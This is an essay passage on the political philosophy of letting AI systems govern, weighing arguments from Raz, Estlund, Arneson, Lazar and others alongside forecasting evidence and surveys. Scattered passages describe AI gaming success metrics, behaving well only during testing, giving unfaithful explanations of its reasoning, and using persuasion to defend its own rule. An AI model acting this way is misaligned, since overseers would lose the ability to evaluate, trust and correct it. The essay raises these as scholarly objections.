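A more modest proposal is that citizens choose the ends and experts, or an AI, choose the means. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano has defended a version of this for human experts. It is appealing because most people know whether they want less poverty, but few have time to compare irrigation schemes. Koster and colleagues similarly separate developing policies from implementing them. They would let AI help develop policy options but keep elected representatives in control of implementation.

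People care about the means as well as the ends. During India's state of emergency from 1975 to 1977, officials pressed millions of people, many of them poor, into sterilisation. The government defended the campaign partly as a way to fight poverty, but many citizens who shared that goal were appalled by the method. Milder cases are more common. Choosing aid recipients by their phone records instead of their occupation changes who gets paid, and it requires someone to analyse whom people call and when.

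Defenders can answer that such concerns belong in the goal. Citizens could forbid some methods and rate how objectionable others are, and the AI would choose the least objectionable one that achieves the goal. This works well for objections that people foresee, provided the system pursues the goal it receives. But a capable system is useful largely because it finds methods that nobody foresaw. In the sharing game, the AI discovered that it could win votes by paying almost nothing to people who put in less than half of their coins. This was a technical detail in the game, where everyone could avoid the penalty by contributing more. In a welfare system, the same rule would cut off people who are too ill to work, and voters would rightly treat it as a moral question.

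The division therefore works better for individual choices than for whole areas of policy. If one option is at least as good as the others on everything people have said they care about, and better on something, an AI can choose it without taking a value judgement away from anyone. Choosing a cheaper company to send the same payments would usually qualify. When one option is better for some purposes and worse for others, as with the sixty and the forty villagers, the AI can work out the consequences and people can choose.

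Somebody still has to write the list of things people care about, and if the list omits one of them, a trade-off can look like a pure improvement. In Togo, an official who listed only accuracy and cost could have approved the use of phone records in the rural programme without considering privacy.

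## The argument that the better decision-maker should decide

Human officials overlook things like privacy too. Supporters of AI rule can concede that a machine would sometimes do the same, because they only need it to do better than the people who decide now. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Results justify political power. Of the arrangements a society could actually adopt, it ought to adopt the one with the best results.
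2. Letting an AI system decide would produce better results than any other arrangement.
3. People could know this before they handed over the power.
4. The AI system should therefore decide.

The argument can apply to a whole state or to a decision about a single tax. It starts from instrumentalism, which *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (Arneson, 2019) defines as the view that a society ought to have whichever system of government would have the best consequences, judged by impartial moral principles. An instrumentalist may care most about rights, or about people treating one another as equals, rather than about wealth or happiness. The test is comparative, so a government with miserable results would still be the right one if every alternative were even slightly worse.

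Plato wanted philosophers to rule because they knew what was good. John Stuart Mill, writing in 1861, wanted to give everyone a vote, but to give several votes to educated people. David Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003), explains that Mill hoped to stop the largest class from passing laws in its own interest, and also thought that political institutions should recognise that some opinions are worth more than others. Philosophers now use the term "epistocracy" for rule by those who know best. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, defends a moderate version that would restrict the vote to politically competent citizens, arguing that everyone has a right to have competent people exercise any power held over them.

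### When it makes sense to obey

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of how one party's judgement could bind another. He called it the service conception because it treats authority as a service to the people who obey. Cyr's *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* applies its three main claims to automated decisions. Raz's later article, *The Problem of Authority*, revises his account and states a further condition about independence.

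Imagine farmers who share a river in a dry summer. Each has good reason to water her crops and to leave enough for the others, but none can tell how much water is coming. An AI system measures the flow and tells each farmer when to open her gate.

- Normal justification thesis: the system has authority over a farmer if she would probably act better on the reasons she already has by treating its schedule as binding than by working out for herself when to open the gate.
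- Dependence thesis: the system should base the schedule mainly on those same reasons, such as the farmers' crops and their duties to one another, and not on what suits the company that built it.
- Pre-emption thesis: the schedule replaces the farmer's own weighing of those reasons. She does not add it to the scales and then decide that her beans look thirsty enough to justify an extra hour.
- Independence condition: on this matter, acting on the right reasons must be more important than deciding for oneself. That is plausible for an irrigation gate but not for the choice of whom to marry.

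Some arithmetic shows the point of pre-emption, which may look like blind obedience. Suppose there are two options each day, the system picks the better one 80% of the time and the farmer 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 44 days in 100, and the system is right on 32 of those. If the farmer follows her own view whenever they disagree, she is right 60% of the time, the same as without the system. Overruling it helps only if she can tell which disagreements are among the 12 where she is right. The same is true of a minister who has the power to overrule an AI.

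If an AI were better than people at identifying what they have reason to do, Raz's account would give it authority over them on the matters where it was better. This authority falls short of a right to govern because it varies by person and subject. A hydrologist who understood a river better than the AI did, for example, would have no reason to obey it about that river.

Cyr also describes ways real systems could fail these tests. Pre-emption means not examining the reasons behind a directive, but fair procedure may require the government to explain the directive. A system may also get people's reasons wrong because its data are incomplete. Public records, for example, contain much more about families who use public assistance than about those with private insurance. Cyr also argues that on some questions, it matters more that the community makes the decision itself than that the decision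 is right. Cyr thinks questions become like this because a society treats them that way, not by nature.

### A duty to consult AI

Some philosophers draw a weaker conclusion, that governments would be obliged to consult a reliable AI. They argue that officials owe the public the best decisions they can reasonably reach, which requires a good method as well as effort. If an AI system were ethically sound and provably gave better answers, an official who refused to consult it would be like a doctor who refused to look at an X-ray. Brennan's later book *Against Democracy* (2016) offers a principle that supports this view, the presumption that it is unjust to damage people's lives through incompetent decisions when a competent method is available.

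This conclusion is much easier to accept, because the official can still disagree with the advice. In practice she may rarely do so. If she has to defend her decision every time she departs from the advice, and never when she follows it, the system will gain real authority without anyone having voted for that.

*Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) examines how a society might go further. It starts from philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elected legislatures with panels of about 300 randomly chosen citizens. Each panel would cover one subject, such as farming, and its members would serve three years. Guerrero expects these panels to reflect public opinion better than politicians do and to govern better, partly because bribing a member would buy only a little influence for a short time.

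Slater argues that if those two benefits were all that mattered, a good enough AI should replace the panels as well. He imagines a system called Landru, named after a computer in *Star Trek*. It gathers everyone's views and proposes policies that people generally agree are far better than politicians' own. Politicians start copying its proposals. One eventually departs from its advice, with bad results, and the public votes to let Landru decide everything.

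Slater thinks this society would have lost something even if every policy were excellent. He compares it to an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without asking. The employer can reasonably feel wronged, even if she would have ordered the same furniture. A people likewise needs to authorise important decisions to remain autonomous. One referendum is not enough, because autonomy is something a group has over time. Slater would let an AI draft laws if the public voted regularly on its proposals and could find out the reasons for them.

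Guerrero's point about bribery counts against Landru. The panels are hard to corrupt because they divide power among many people who each serve briefly. Landru would concentrate power in a single permanent system, and anyone who could influence its design would gain more than they could by bribing any politician.

### Whether knowing best makes anyone the boss

Estlund has the best-known reply to the claim that results justify power. According to a summary by Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a philosophy blog, he accepts that political questions can have true answers and that some people know more of them than others. But he denies that knowing more gives anyone authority, and he calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy. In a 2006 exchange in Cato Unbound, an online magazine, he answers the expert with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right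 were enough, the truth of Catholicism would entitle Catholics to rule everyone else.

Estlund holds that a claim to expertise can justify power only if it is acceptable from a wide range of reasonable viewpoints, including mistaken ones. Graduates' claim to expertise fails this test, even though education generally helps people govern. Graduates might share a bias that outweighs what they have learned, and a citizen could reasonably suspect this even after researchers had ruled out the obvious sources of bias, such as race and class.

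The same suspicion applies to an AI system, which could have absorbed a bias from its training data or from the people who chose its goals. But Estlund mainly objects to ranking some citizens above others, and that objection is weaker against an AI than against the graduates, because the AI would rank above all citizens alike.

The economist Bryan Caplan, who had argued for giving economists more influence, replied in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities boss people around too. He argued that a panel of economists that blocks a tariff stops the majority from bossing consumers. He added that if it is arrogant to command people because one knows better, it is more arrogant to command them without knowing better. Estlund conceded in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that majorities do boss people and that his question sometimes has a good answer. Landa and Pevnick point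 out in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy* that representative democracy, even with elections, also lets some citizens rule over others.

Arneson agrees that experts have no right to rule, but he thinks voters have none either, and that either group should have power only where this would lead to better results. He imagines a boat full of refugees sinking near a crowded beach. A few of the sunbathers have lifeguard training, and they can save everyone if the others follow their orders. The others have a duty to help, and since they can help effectively only by obeying, they have a duty to obey the lifeguards even if nobody elected them.

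The example is persuasive partly because everyone on the beach wants the same thing, the emergency will soon be over, and lifeguard training is easy to recognise. Much public policy has none of these features. More evidence about AI would not settle the dispute between Arneson and Estlund. Arneson thinks disagreement about who is competent matters only as a sign that competence is hard to identify, whereas Estlund thinks it matters in itself, because people are entitled to a justification they could reasonably accept.

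### How good AI's policy judgement is

Formulas have a long record of beating experts at prediction. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and his colleagues reviewed 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared formulas with experts. The formula was clearly more accurate in about half of the studies, and the experts in only eight. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied political experts for about twenty years, found that they predicted no better than crude rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

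Forecasting tournaments test AI directly on political and economic questions, such as how likely a central bank is to cut its rate by June. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuous test of this kind, reported average scores of about 0.08 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and about 0.10 for the best language model. It projected that the models would catch up around the end of 2026. A system from the British company Mantic had already finished eighth among several hundred entrants in a tournament that summer. Much stronger models have come out since, so AI may well now forecast as accurately as the best people, and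 it can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon.

A government needs more than this. Tournament questions usually resolve within months, whereas a school reform may take fifteen years to show its effects. The questions also tend to be about what will happen, while a minister needs to know what would happen under each of several policies, only one of which she will try. In the closest tests so far, described earlier, language models predicted the results of economic trials with some success, but predicted the responses of American households only a little better than an assumption of no change.

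An average score can also hide rare but very costly mistakes. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions, and in 999 of them it does $1 million better than the minister would have. In the other one, it misreads an unusual situation and does $2 billion worse. The country ends up about $1 billion poorer than if the minister had made every decision, even though the AI did better in 99.9% of them.

Even an AI with the best judgement might decide better with people's help. Aristotle made this point about wise rulers, as Estlund explains. The best student in a class would do better on a test together with the next few best than alone. But Aristotle allowed that someone could be so much wiser than others that consulting them would only do harm. Something similar has happened in chess. For some years after computers overtook the world champion, a person and a program together could beat the program alone,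 but human help now adds little. Human help may remain useful for longer in policy, because people know things about their own lives that an AI has to learn from them. But the AI could ask them and then decide without giving anybody a vote.

Better decisions also do not guarantee better results. Arneson points out that experts might write better laws and still leave a society worse off, if having a vote makes people more public-spirited and more willing to cooperate. *Estlund on Epistocracy* adds that the options available may depend on who is choosing. Residents might pay a water charge set by a council they elected but refuse to pay the same charge if a machine set it, so a mediocre plan from the council could work better than an excellent one from the machine.

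### Checking judgement better than one's own

People often rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. A patient can choose a surgeon by the survival rate of the surgeon's patients, and Raz's account allows citizens to judge an authority in the same way. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, calls this the most promising route to legitimate AI authority but thinks it becomes less reliable as the gap in ability between humans and AI grows.

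One difficulty is that there may be too few cases to tell who decides better. Suppose ministers choose the better policy 60% of the time and an AI does so 70% of the time. To have a good chance of detecting even this large improvement statistically, one would need about 350 decisions from each. A benefits office makes that many in a day, but a government may reform its pension system once in a generation, and its critics will still disagree about whether the reform worked.

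Rost also warns that a highly capable AI could foresee how people would measure its success and influence the measurements. If it had to reduce poverty as recorded in a household survey, it might find policies that improved the survey results more than people's lives. Its overseers would then need a better measure, but the AI might be the only one able to tell whether the new measure captured what people cared about, so they would have to rely on the AI in deciding how to judge it. A good record would be even weaker evidence if the AI behaved well only during testing.

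This problem is less serious where an answer is easier to check than to find. Working out a city's bus timetable is hard, but a clerk can check that no bus is due in two places at once. Policies with quick, visible effects are also fairly easy to check. A government could let an AI set the water charges in fifty randomly chosen towns, leave fifty others as they were, and have independent statisticians count the households with running water two years later.

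Other AI systems could examine the reasoning behind larger decisions, but people would need grounds to believe that these systems did not have the same faults. People also could not just trust the most persuasive explanation. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones.

Moral judgement is harder still to test. Arneson notes that nobody knows how to construct a neutral test of the ability to recognise justice, because whoever marks the answers has to decide what justice requires. Statisticians can check an AI's prediction of how many families a dam would lift out of poverty, but they cannot score its decision to build the dam instead of paying poor families now. Arneson describes an alternative, which is to give power to a group for its values instead of its expertise. He calls this the Bolshevik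 strategy and says that it has a horrible record in practice. With an AI, people could at least try to write the values down in advance, but they would first have to agree on them.

Mill thought people would accept unequal influence as long as they could understand the grounds for it. An AI could meet that condition in the water trial, where anyone can count the taps, but not yet in decisions about pensions or war.

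### The comparison with existing governments

Supporters of AI rule rightly object when critics compare it with an ideal democracy instead of with real governments, which neglect the future partly because voters let them. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters reward politicians for relief after a natural disaster but not for preparing for one, although a dollar of preparation prevents about $15 of later damage. An AI that did not face re-election could spend more on preparation if its goals gave enough weight to the future.

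Corruption can be worse than short-sightedness. The economists Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson found that Ugandan schools in the early 1990s received, on average, only 13% of the money the central government granted them for non-wage expenses. Local officials kept most of the rest. Even an AI that was not very intelligent could have done better by paying the schools directly.

But the same standard applies to the AI. Arneson warns that finding a fault in democracy does not show that another system would be better, just as a market failure does not show that regulation would help. A fair comparison would therefore be between existing governments and an AI as governments would actually buy, instruct and maintain it. For example, a ministry that steals school grants may also corrupt the contract for the AI system that distributes those grants.

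AI decision-making should also be compared with reformed human government. The Ugandan government began to publish the school grants in newspapers so that parents and teachers knew how much to expect, and by 2001 schools were receiving more than 80% of the money, although other reforms may have contributed. Elected officials could likewise use AI advice, publish it, and keep the final decision. That would provide much of the benefit of better judgement without requiring anyone to accept a new ruler. To justify giving AI the final decision, supporters would have to show that taking it away from officials improves the results. This would be easiest to show where officials understand the advice but ignore it for their own gain, as those who kept the school money probably would have done.

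## Objections that stand even if the AI governs well

Suppose an AI system runs a country's water policy, takes no bribes and chooses better than any minister has. It decides to flood a valley where 400 people live to supply water to a city of two million. Foreign engineers check the decision and agree that no other site would have done less harm. The villagers therefore can't complain that the policy was wrong, but they might still complain that nobody can tell them why it had to be their valley, that a machine had no business acting in the country's name, that no person made the decision, that they had no say in it, or that they never agreed to live under such a system.

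An instrumentalist like Arneson would dismiss all five complaints unless they were evidence of worse results. Anyone who thinks power needs more than good results to justify it has to ask how serious each complaint is, and whether it makes AI rule impermissible or is only a reason against it.

### Nobody can explain the decision

Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues roughly as follows:

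1. Good results do not by themselves justify power over other people. Those who hold it must also follow rules, stay within limits, answer to challenges and have the community's authorisation.
2. These conditions hold only if reasonably competent citizens can find out whether they hold.
3. Citizens cannot find out if nobody can explain how the system reaches its decisions.
4. An AI system that nobody can explain therefore lacks legitimacy, even when it decides correctly.

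Lazar defends the second premise against the objection that it is too strong, since a government could presumably follow all the rules in secret. He imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random. The computer notifies only the people it picks and keeps no record. If one of the constables orders you to pick up some litter, she can't prove her authority, and Lazar doubts that you have any reason to obey her. He also compares authorisation to consent, which means little if people don't know what they are agreeing to. He thinks a community governs itself only if it has some understanding of why its representatives act as they do. Similarly, someone who follows her horoscope and happens to prosper is less in charge of her life than someone who makes the same choices and understands them.

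Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, faced a real version of this problem, which Rost also discusses. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had seen a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. The company that owned COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could not check how it had produced his score. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court upheld the sentence but said that judges must not let such a score determine a sentence.

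The philosopher John Danaher calls government by algorithm "algocracy", a word he took from the sociologist A. Aneesh. His 2016 article models its objection on Estlund's worry about rule by experts. Danaher thinks public decisions are legitimate only if people can follow them and take part in them, and algorithms that outperform people make both harder. People could resist such systems, but they would lose the benefits. They could also try to keep up by reviewing what the algorithms produce or improving their own abilities, but Danaher doubts that either would work.

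Lazar is more hopeful, partly because he doesn't ask for an explanation of every decision. He asks that those in power be able to give one on demand, mainly to the political community rather than to the person affected. The explanation should show which rules the system applied, what evidence it used, and who authorised whom, back to the voters. It should also show whether the decision would have changed if the data had been slightly different, or if a morally irrelevant fact, such as someone's race, had been different. If publishing a rule would let people exploit it, like the villagers who kept their thatched roofs, officials could explain it to elected representatives in private.

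Defenders of AI reply that human decisions are opaque too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair on the far right, but when asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position. A minister may be just as wrong about why she chose a valley. Lazar answers that a ministry can explain a decision without knowing how anyone's mind reached it, by showing what procedure it followed, what evidence it had and whether it treated similar cases alike. But he accepts that software could keep the same records, so his answer also supports the case for AI.

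An AI's own account of its reasons would not be enough, because it can leave out what influenced the decision. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic reported a similar problem with models that reason step by step.

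People accept medicines that work for reasons nobody understands, but they often have less reason to accept policies on the same terms. Lazar points out that patients can rely on clinical trials, usually have grounds to trust their doctors, and want the same outcome as their doctors do. Citizens often have none of these assurances about their government. An AI that governs well might pursue the outcomes they want, but they would still need some way to know that it does.

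The objection therefore rules out an AI that works in secret or leaves no usable record, but not all AI. The objection matters most where the AI's judgement is furthest ahead of people's. If the system chose the valley by weighing thousands of effects that no engineer could follow, citizens would have to choose between the better decision and one they understood. Lazar accepts that a sufficiently important result can outweigh the demand for legitimacy, so a country facing a deadly drought might reasonably choose the better decision.

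### A machine acting in the public's name

Dorfman and Harel, in *Reclaiming the Public*, think that what makes institutions public is that they act in the citizens' name. A charity that digs wells acts for the villagers who drink from them, but it doesn't act in their name. When an institution acts in the citizens' name, its decisions are also the citizens' own, so citizens can be responsible for them.

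In the book's chapter on AI, *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), Dorfman and Harel start from the premise that the value of some decisions depends on who makes them and how, as well as on how good they are. A decision counts as the public's own, they argue, only if people can see how officials reached it, take part in making it and challenge it. AI algorithms often fail these conditions, and Dorfman and Harel think the reasons are structural, so better technology would not remove them. They conclude that extensive use of AI in public institutions undermines the public's authorship of its decisions. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, they reject the view, roughly Raz's, that authority is only a service that helps people act on the right reasons.

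Frost (2024), in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary administration. Officials argue with one another and with elected representatives, and draw on practical knowledge that nobody has written down. Frost thinks these exchanges help an administration work out what a divided public wants. For example, an official planning a reservoir might learn from a member of parliament that the villagers bury their dead beside the river, ask a colleague how another district moved a cemetery, and change the plan. Frost argues that machine learning fits badly with this work, and would do so even if developers removed bias and opacity.

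The obvious reply is that an AI can apply rules the public has made. When a computer calculates a person's tax bill from rates that parliament voted for, hardly anyone thinks the bill is no longer a public act. Software may even follow parliament's rules more closely than officials do, since officials have opinions of their own.

This reply works as long as the rules settle the case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers cars, but somebody has to decide whether it covers bicycles or toy cars. An instruction such as "supply the city at the least cost to everyone affected" leaves much more undecided, and an AI that decides the rest makes policy the public has not chosen.

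The claim that AI must fail for structural reasons is harder to defend now that language models can hold a conversation. A system could publish its plan for the reservoir, hear objections from all 400 villagers, answer each one and revise the plan, which is more than many ministries do. The AI still would not be a member of the public, but membership may not be essential. Mark Carney, a Canadian, became governor of the Bank of England in 2013, and his decisions were British public acts because he held the post under British law and an elected government had chosen him.

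The authorship objection is compatible with an AI that applies settled rules, or that drafts plans for a parliament to debate and adopt. It is much stronger against an AI that makes law or sets goals on its own, because such an AI is not carrying out an earlier public decision.

### When no person takes the decision

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, asks what people would lose if an AI consistently reached the same conclusions as human experts. The argument starts from what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people owe one another as moral agents whether or not they admire each other. Susienka thinks that some decisions, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, affect a person so deeply that this respect requires a human to make them. The decision-maker must understand what the decision means for that particular person,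 stand behind it and tell them, which Susienka calls bearing the moral weight. On this view, an AI cannot do this because it lacks self-awareness and does not share human vulnerability. It also judges a defendant by statistics about people who resemble her, when she deserves a judgement about her own case.

People who hand over such decisions also lose occasions to question the rules behind them. A judge who has to imprison people for minor drug offences is likely to ask from time to time whether the law is just. If software passes the sentences, fewer people have to face that question. Susienka draws here on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracies start to break down when citizens feel that their contributions don't matter.

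One might reply that many officials do not bear the moral weight of their decisions now. A caseworker with 200 files may refuse a family in four minutes and send a standard letter. But this could be as much a reason to hire more caseworkers as to delegate the decisions to AI.

The number of mistakes is a more serious difficulty. Suppose 1,000 patients apply for an expensive treatment, and officials would decide 100 cases wrongly but an AI only 60. Insisting on human decisions then means 40 more wrong decisions. A patient choosing in advance between a 10% and a 6% risk of a wrong decision might well prefer the AI. Susienka accepts that some people would, especially if the courts or hospitals had a history of treating them unfairly, and does not think anyone should stop them.

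A government could have a person approve what the AI proposes, but Susienka doubts that this would be enough, because reviewers come under pressure to agree with the machine. The legal scholar Karen Yeung, whom Susienka quotes, warns that reviewers can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system they only partly control.

Susienka's argument convincingly supports a right to a human decision in a small number of grave decisions about an identified person, especially when a judge or doctor already has a duty to that person. Susienka would leave the exact boundaries to public debate. The argument has little bearing on a water charge or an interest rate. The flooded valley falls in between, and the villagers could reasonably expect a minister to come and face them.

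Dignity therefore matters most in decisions about individual cases, and authorship in making law or setting goals. A government that wanted to respect both would begin by delegating technical policy, such as how quickly to fill a reservoir.

### The non-delegable core

Zeynep Engin and David Hand go further than Susienka. In *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025), they argue that some functions of government must stay under human authority however capable AI becomes, because democratic legitimacy requires it. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, develop the idea and include four kinds of decision:

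- decisions about fundamental rights
- decisions that use coercive power
- decisions with irreversible consequences
- decisions that need moral judgement about circumstances nobody could fully specify in advance

Engin and colleagues argue that a person must take part in making such decisions, and that reviewing the results afterwards is not enough. They give three reasons. Somebody has to be accountable, meaning that others can punish or remove them. The chain of authorisation has to end with a person. Somebody has to be able to answer, perhaps years later, for consequences that nobody foresaw. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. The argument from Engin and colleagues does not depend on any such weakness, so it would still apply to an AI that decided perfectly.

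They expect better AI to make the problem worse, because as a system improves, its overseers become less able to question it and feel more pressure to defer to it. Rost adds that if the gap in ability became very large, the different parts of accountability would tend to fail together, whereas in a central bank they can work independently.

Engin and colleagues reject the argument that humans remain responsible because they write the rules the AI follows, since core decisions are those that written rules do not settle. They also reject using a second AI to check the first, because this lengthens the chain of authorisation without putting a person at the end of it. The strongest objection, in their view, is that software can be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this, but say that these qualities improve what the system does without changing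 who is responsible for it.

Engin and colleagues extend the core to patterns as well as single decisions. When a social network removes one post, it rarely matters much, but millions of removals can narrow public debate. They want an institution that can spot such a pattern and has the power to correct it.

The list's main weakness is its breadth. Nearly everything a state does rests on coercion, including a speed camera that issues fines and a computer that calculates tax. Taken literally, the list would return much routine work to human officials. A similar US rule stops federal agencies from outsourcing "inherently governmental functions", and Rookard acknowledges in *Inherently Human Functions* that it has often confused and frustrated agencies. Rookard still wants a matching category of decisions that agencies may not hand to algorithms, but would concentrate on lasting harm that is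 hard to put right, let the groups most affected help fill in the details, and allow people to sue if an agency harmed them by breaking the rule. Rookard's approach would be easier to apply than a test based on coercion.

Accountability may not require a person in every decision either. Engin and colleagues describe how ministers traditionally answered to parliament for everything their officials did. Ministers saw almost none of their officials' decisions. If a minister can answer for a caseworker she has never met, she could perhaps also answer for software she chose to install. The comparison is imperfect, because a caseworker can be sacked and can refuse an unlawful order. But if a named minister lost office when the system failed, that would provide much of the accountability Engin and colleagues want.

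It would be reasonable to ask for more in the case of the valley. A government floods very few valleys, so a minister has time to study the plan, meet the villagers and make the decision herself.

### An equal say

The political philosophers Thomas Christiano and Niko Kolodny value democracy partly because it treats people as equals. Christiano's argument runs roughly like this:

1. Everyone's interests matter equally, and a society should treat people as equals in a way they can all see.
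2. People disagree about what equal treatment requires, and each of them tends to see justice from the standpoint of their own interests.
3. While they disagree, they can all see that they are equals only if each has an equal say.
4. Taking away someone's say therefore treats that person as an inferior, even if the government looks after their interests well.

Kolodny starts from an objection to hierarchy. A servant with a kind master may live comfortably, but still stands below another person. A citizen can make the same complaint if her ruler has far more power over her than she has over the ruler. If everybody has an equal opportunity to influence political decisions, those decisions do not put any citizen above another.

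Rule by AI seems to avoid placing some people above others, because a machine is not a person and so is nobody's social superior. Its subjects would also be equal in having no say. Each person's loss of influence might also look very small. The statistician Andrew Gelman, the economist Aaron Edlin and the forecaster Nate Silver estimated that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election.

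But that number leaves out voters' collective power to remove a government. They would lose this power under an AI ruler, even if each of them had little influence alone.

The reply also does not answer Christiano's objection. An AI needs some rule for weighing the valley against the city's water, and people disagree about what that rule should be. If the system favours the city, the villagers can see that somebody else's idea of fairness prevailed and that they had no chance to contest it. They might also have lost a vote, but their votes would have counted as much as anyone else's.

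An AI could try to predict how everyone would vote, then act on the predicted result. In Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, a computer questions a single citizen and works out from his answers how the whole country would have voted. Even if the computer's prediction were perfect, the other citizens would not have decided anything.

The power of those who train, run and update the system creates a further problem for equality. Lazar points out that the head of the company behind COMPAS could tell the engineers to use one definition of fairness instead of another, and so affect bail decisions in dozens of places. Previously, nobody could do that except through the courts or the legislature. If a minister and 30 engineers can change the goals of an AI that governs 50 million people, those 31 people have far more power than everyone else, and most citizens will not know who they are.

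If nobody could change the AI, no person would stand above the rest, and Kolodny's objection might not apply. But few people would want a ruler that nobody could correct. If voters could change the AI's goals, they would again have an equal say, and the AI would work within a mandate instead of ruling. The equality objection is therefore compatible with letting an AI decide within limits that voters can revise, but it counts strongly against letting the AI set the goals.

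### What people say about AI in government

The objection about consent seems easier to answer, because a government could ask people whether they want to live under an AI. Several surveys have included similar questions. In 2019, IE University in Spain found that a quarter of Europeans were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country.

A 2021 survey asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to people's data. In Europe, 51% of respondents were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain and 59% in Italy, but 69% of British respondents were against. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents were in favour and 60% of Americans were against.

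The 2021 IE University survey question combined two proposals, having fewer politicians and using an AI, and the first is popular on its own. In September 2020, about 70% of voters in an Italian referendum approved cutting parliament from 945 members to 600. Some Italians who supported the AI proposal in the survey may mainly have wanted fewer politicians. Susienka cites the same survey and thinks it should prompt people to ask how far division and mistrust explain the result.

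Public support for AI also seems to depend on the task. A 2025 IE University survey of more than 3,000 people in ten European countries found that 79% supported AI in public services such as managing traffic, but 64% opposed using it in parole decisions. This fits Susienka's view that grave decisions about individuals need a person.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, runs regular online discussions called Global Dialogues with about a thousand people from more than 60 countries. In 2025, participants reported more trust in AI chatbots than in their elected representatives. They also trusted the chatbots more than the companies behind them, even though those companies control the chatbots. People may trust a chatbot's answers without wanting it to govern.

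In an experiment published in 2020, the communication researchers Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich gave 572 people in Germany descriptions of how the European Union might decide its budget. Politicians decided alone in one version, an AI alone in another, and the two together in a third. Participants judged the present system, in which politicians decide alone, the most open to citizens. They rated politicians working with AI as highly as politicians alone on the quality of the process and its results, but they tended to regard an AI that decided alone as illegitimate.

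The evidence suggests that many people welcome AI as a tool of government and far fewer want it to rule. But almost none of the respondents have lived under the arrangement they were asked to judge, and their views could change quickly if they did.

### Why acceptance is not legitimacy

Even unanimous support in a survey would not show that an AI had a right to rule, because people can be wrong about who has that right.

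Acceptance and legitimacy are easy to confuse because many social scientists use "legitimacy" to mean the belief that a power is rightful. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, deliberately uses the word this way, for a practical reason. Social networks let far more people publish, but the public still came to question why a few companies should set the rules. Abiri thinks even a perfectly benevolent AI could meet the same resistance. To avoid this, Abiri argues that institutions people already recognise should set the rules for AI and give reasons in a form that local people find credible, and that anyone affected should be able to get a decision reviewed. These are sensible ways to win acceptance, and some would also improve legitimacy.

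A government can have either acceptance or legitimacy without the other. In December 1851 Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, the president of France, dissolved the parliament, had opponents arrested and then asked voters to approve. According to the official count, more than 90% did, but their approval did not make his actions legitimate. When American federal courts ordered Southern schools to admit black pupils in the 1950s, many white residents refused to accept the rulings, but the courts had the right to make them.

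Public acceptance is especially weak evidence for an AI's right to rule, because AI systems are good at producing it. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems changed people's opinions more than elite debaters did. A governing AI could use the same skill to defend its own position. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that acceptance of a power does not help to justify it if the power produced that acceptance by coercion. A similar point seems to apply when a ruler produces acceptance by persuasion that citizens cannot match or check.

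Boehmer (2024) reports that studies generally find people regard decisions by algorithms as less legitimate than human ones, and adds that including a person may raise perceived legitimacy even if the decisions get worse. A ministry that cared only about acceptance could therefore hire people to sign off on the AI's decisions, even if those people introduced mistakes.

Public opinion still matters. People who reject an AI may refuse to pay its water charges, and widespread anger may mean that the system has overlooked something. Free and informed consent also matters morally, because it can make permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who consents. But one person's consent does not cover another. Lazar makes this point about people who accept an online platform's terms and give away data that reveals facts about others. Similarly, if 51% of voters approved AI rule in a referendum,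 they would not have consented on behalf of the 49% who voted against it.

### Whether a vote for AI rule would bind later voters

Democracies impose the majority's choice on the losing side. This can be fair partly because the losers may win next time. A vote for permanent AI rule would take that chance away from them, and from everyone too young to vote.

Supporters can answer that constitutions already bind people who never voted for them. Americans still live under a constitution that a few dozen men drafted in 1787. They can add that people can be wise to limit their own future choices. Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Voters who knew they tended to neglect the future might put a wiser ruler in charge to guard against that tendency.

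A referendum that established lasting AI rule would bind people who had no vote in it, whereas Ulysses tied up only himself, and only until his ship had passed the Sirens. Thirty years after the referendum, everyone under 48 would have been too young to vote in it, including about half of all adults in a country with the same mix of ages as Britain today.

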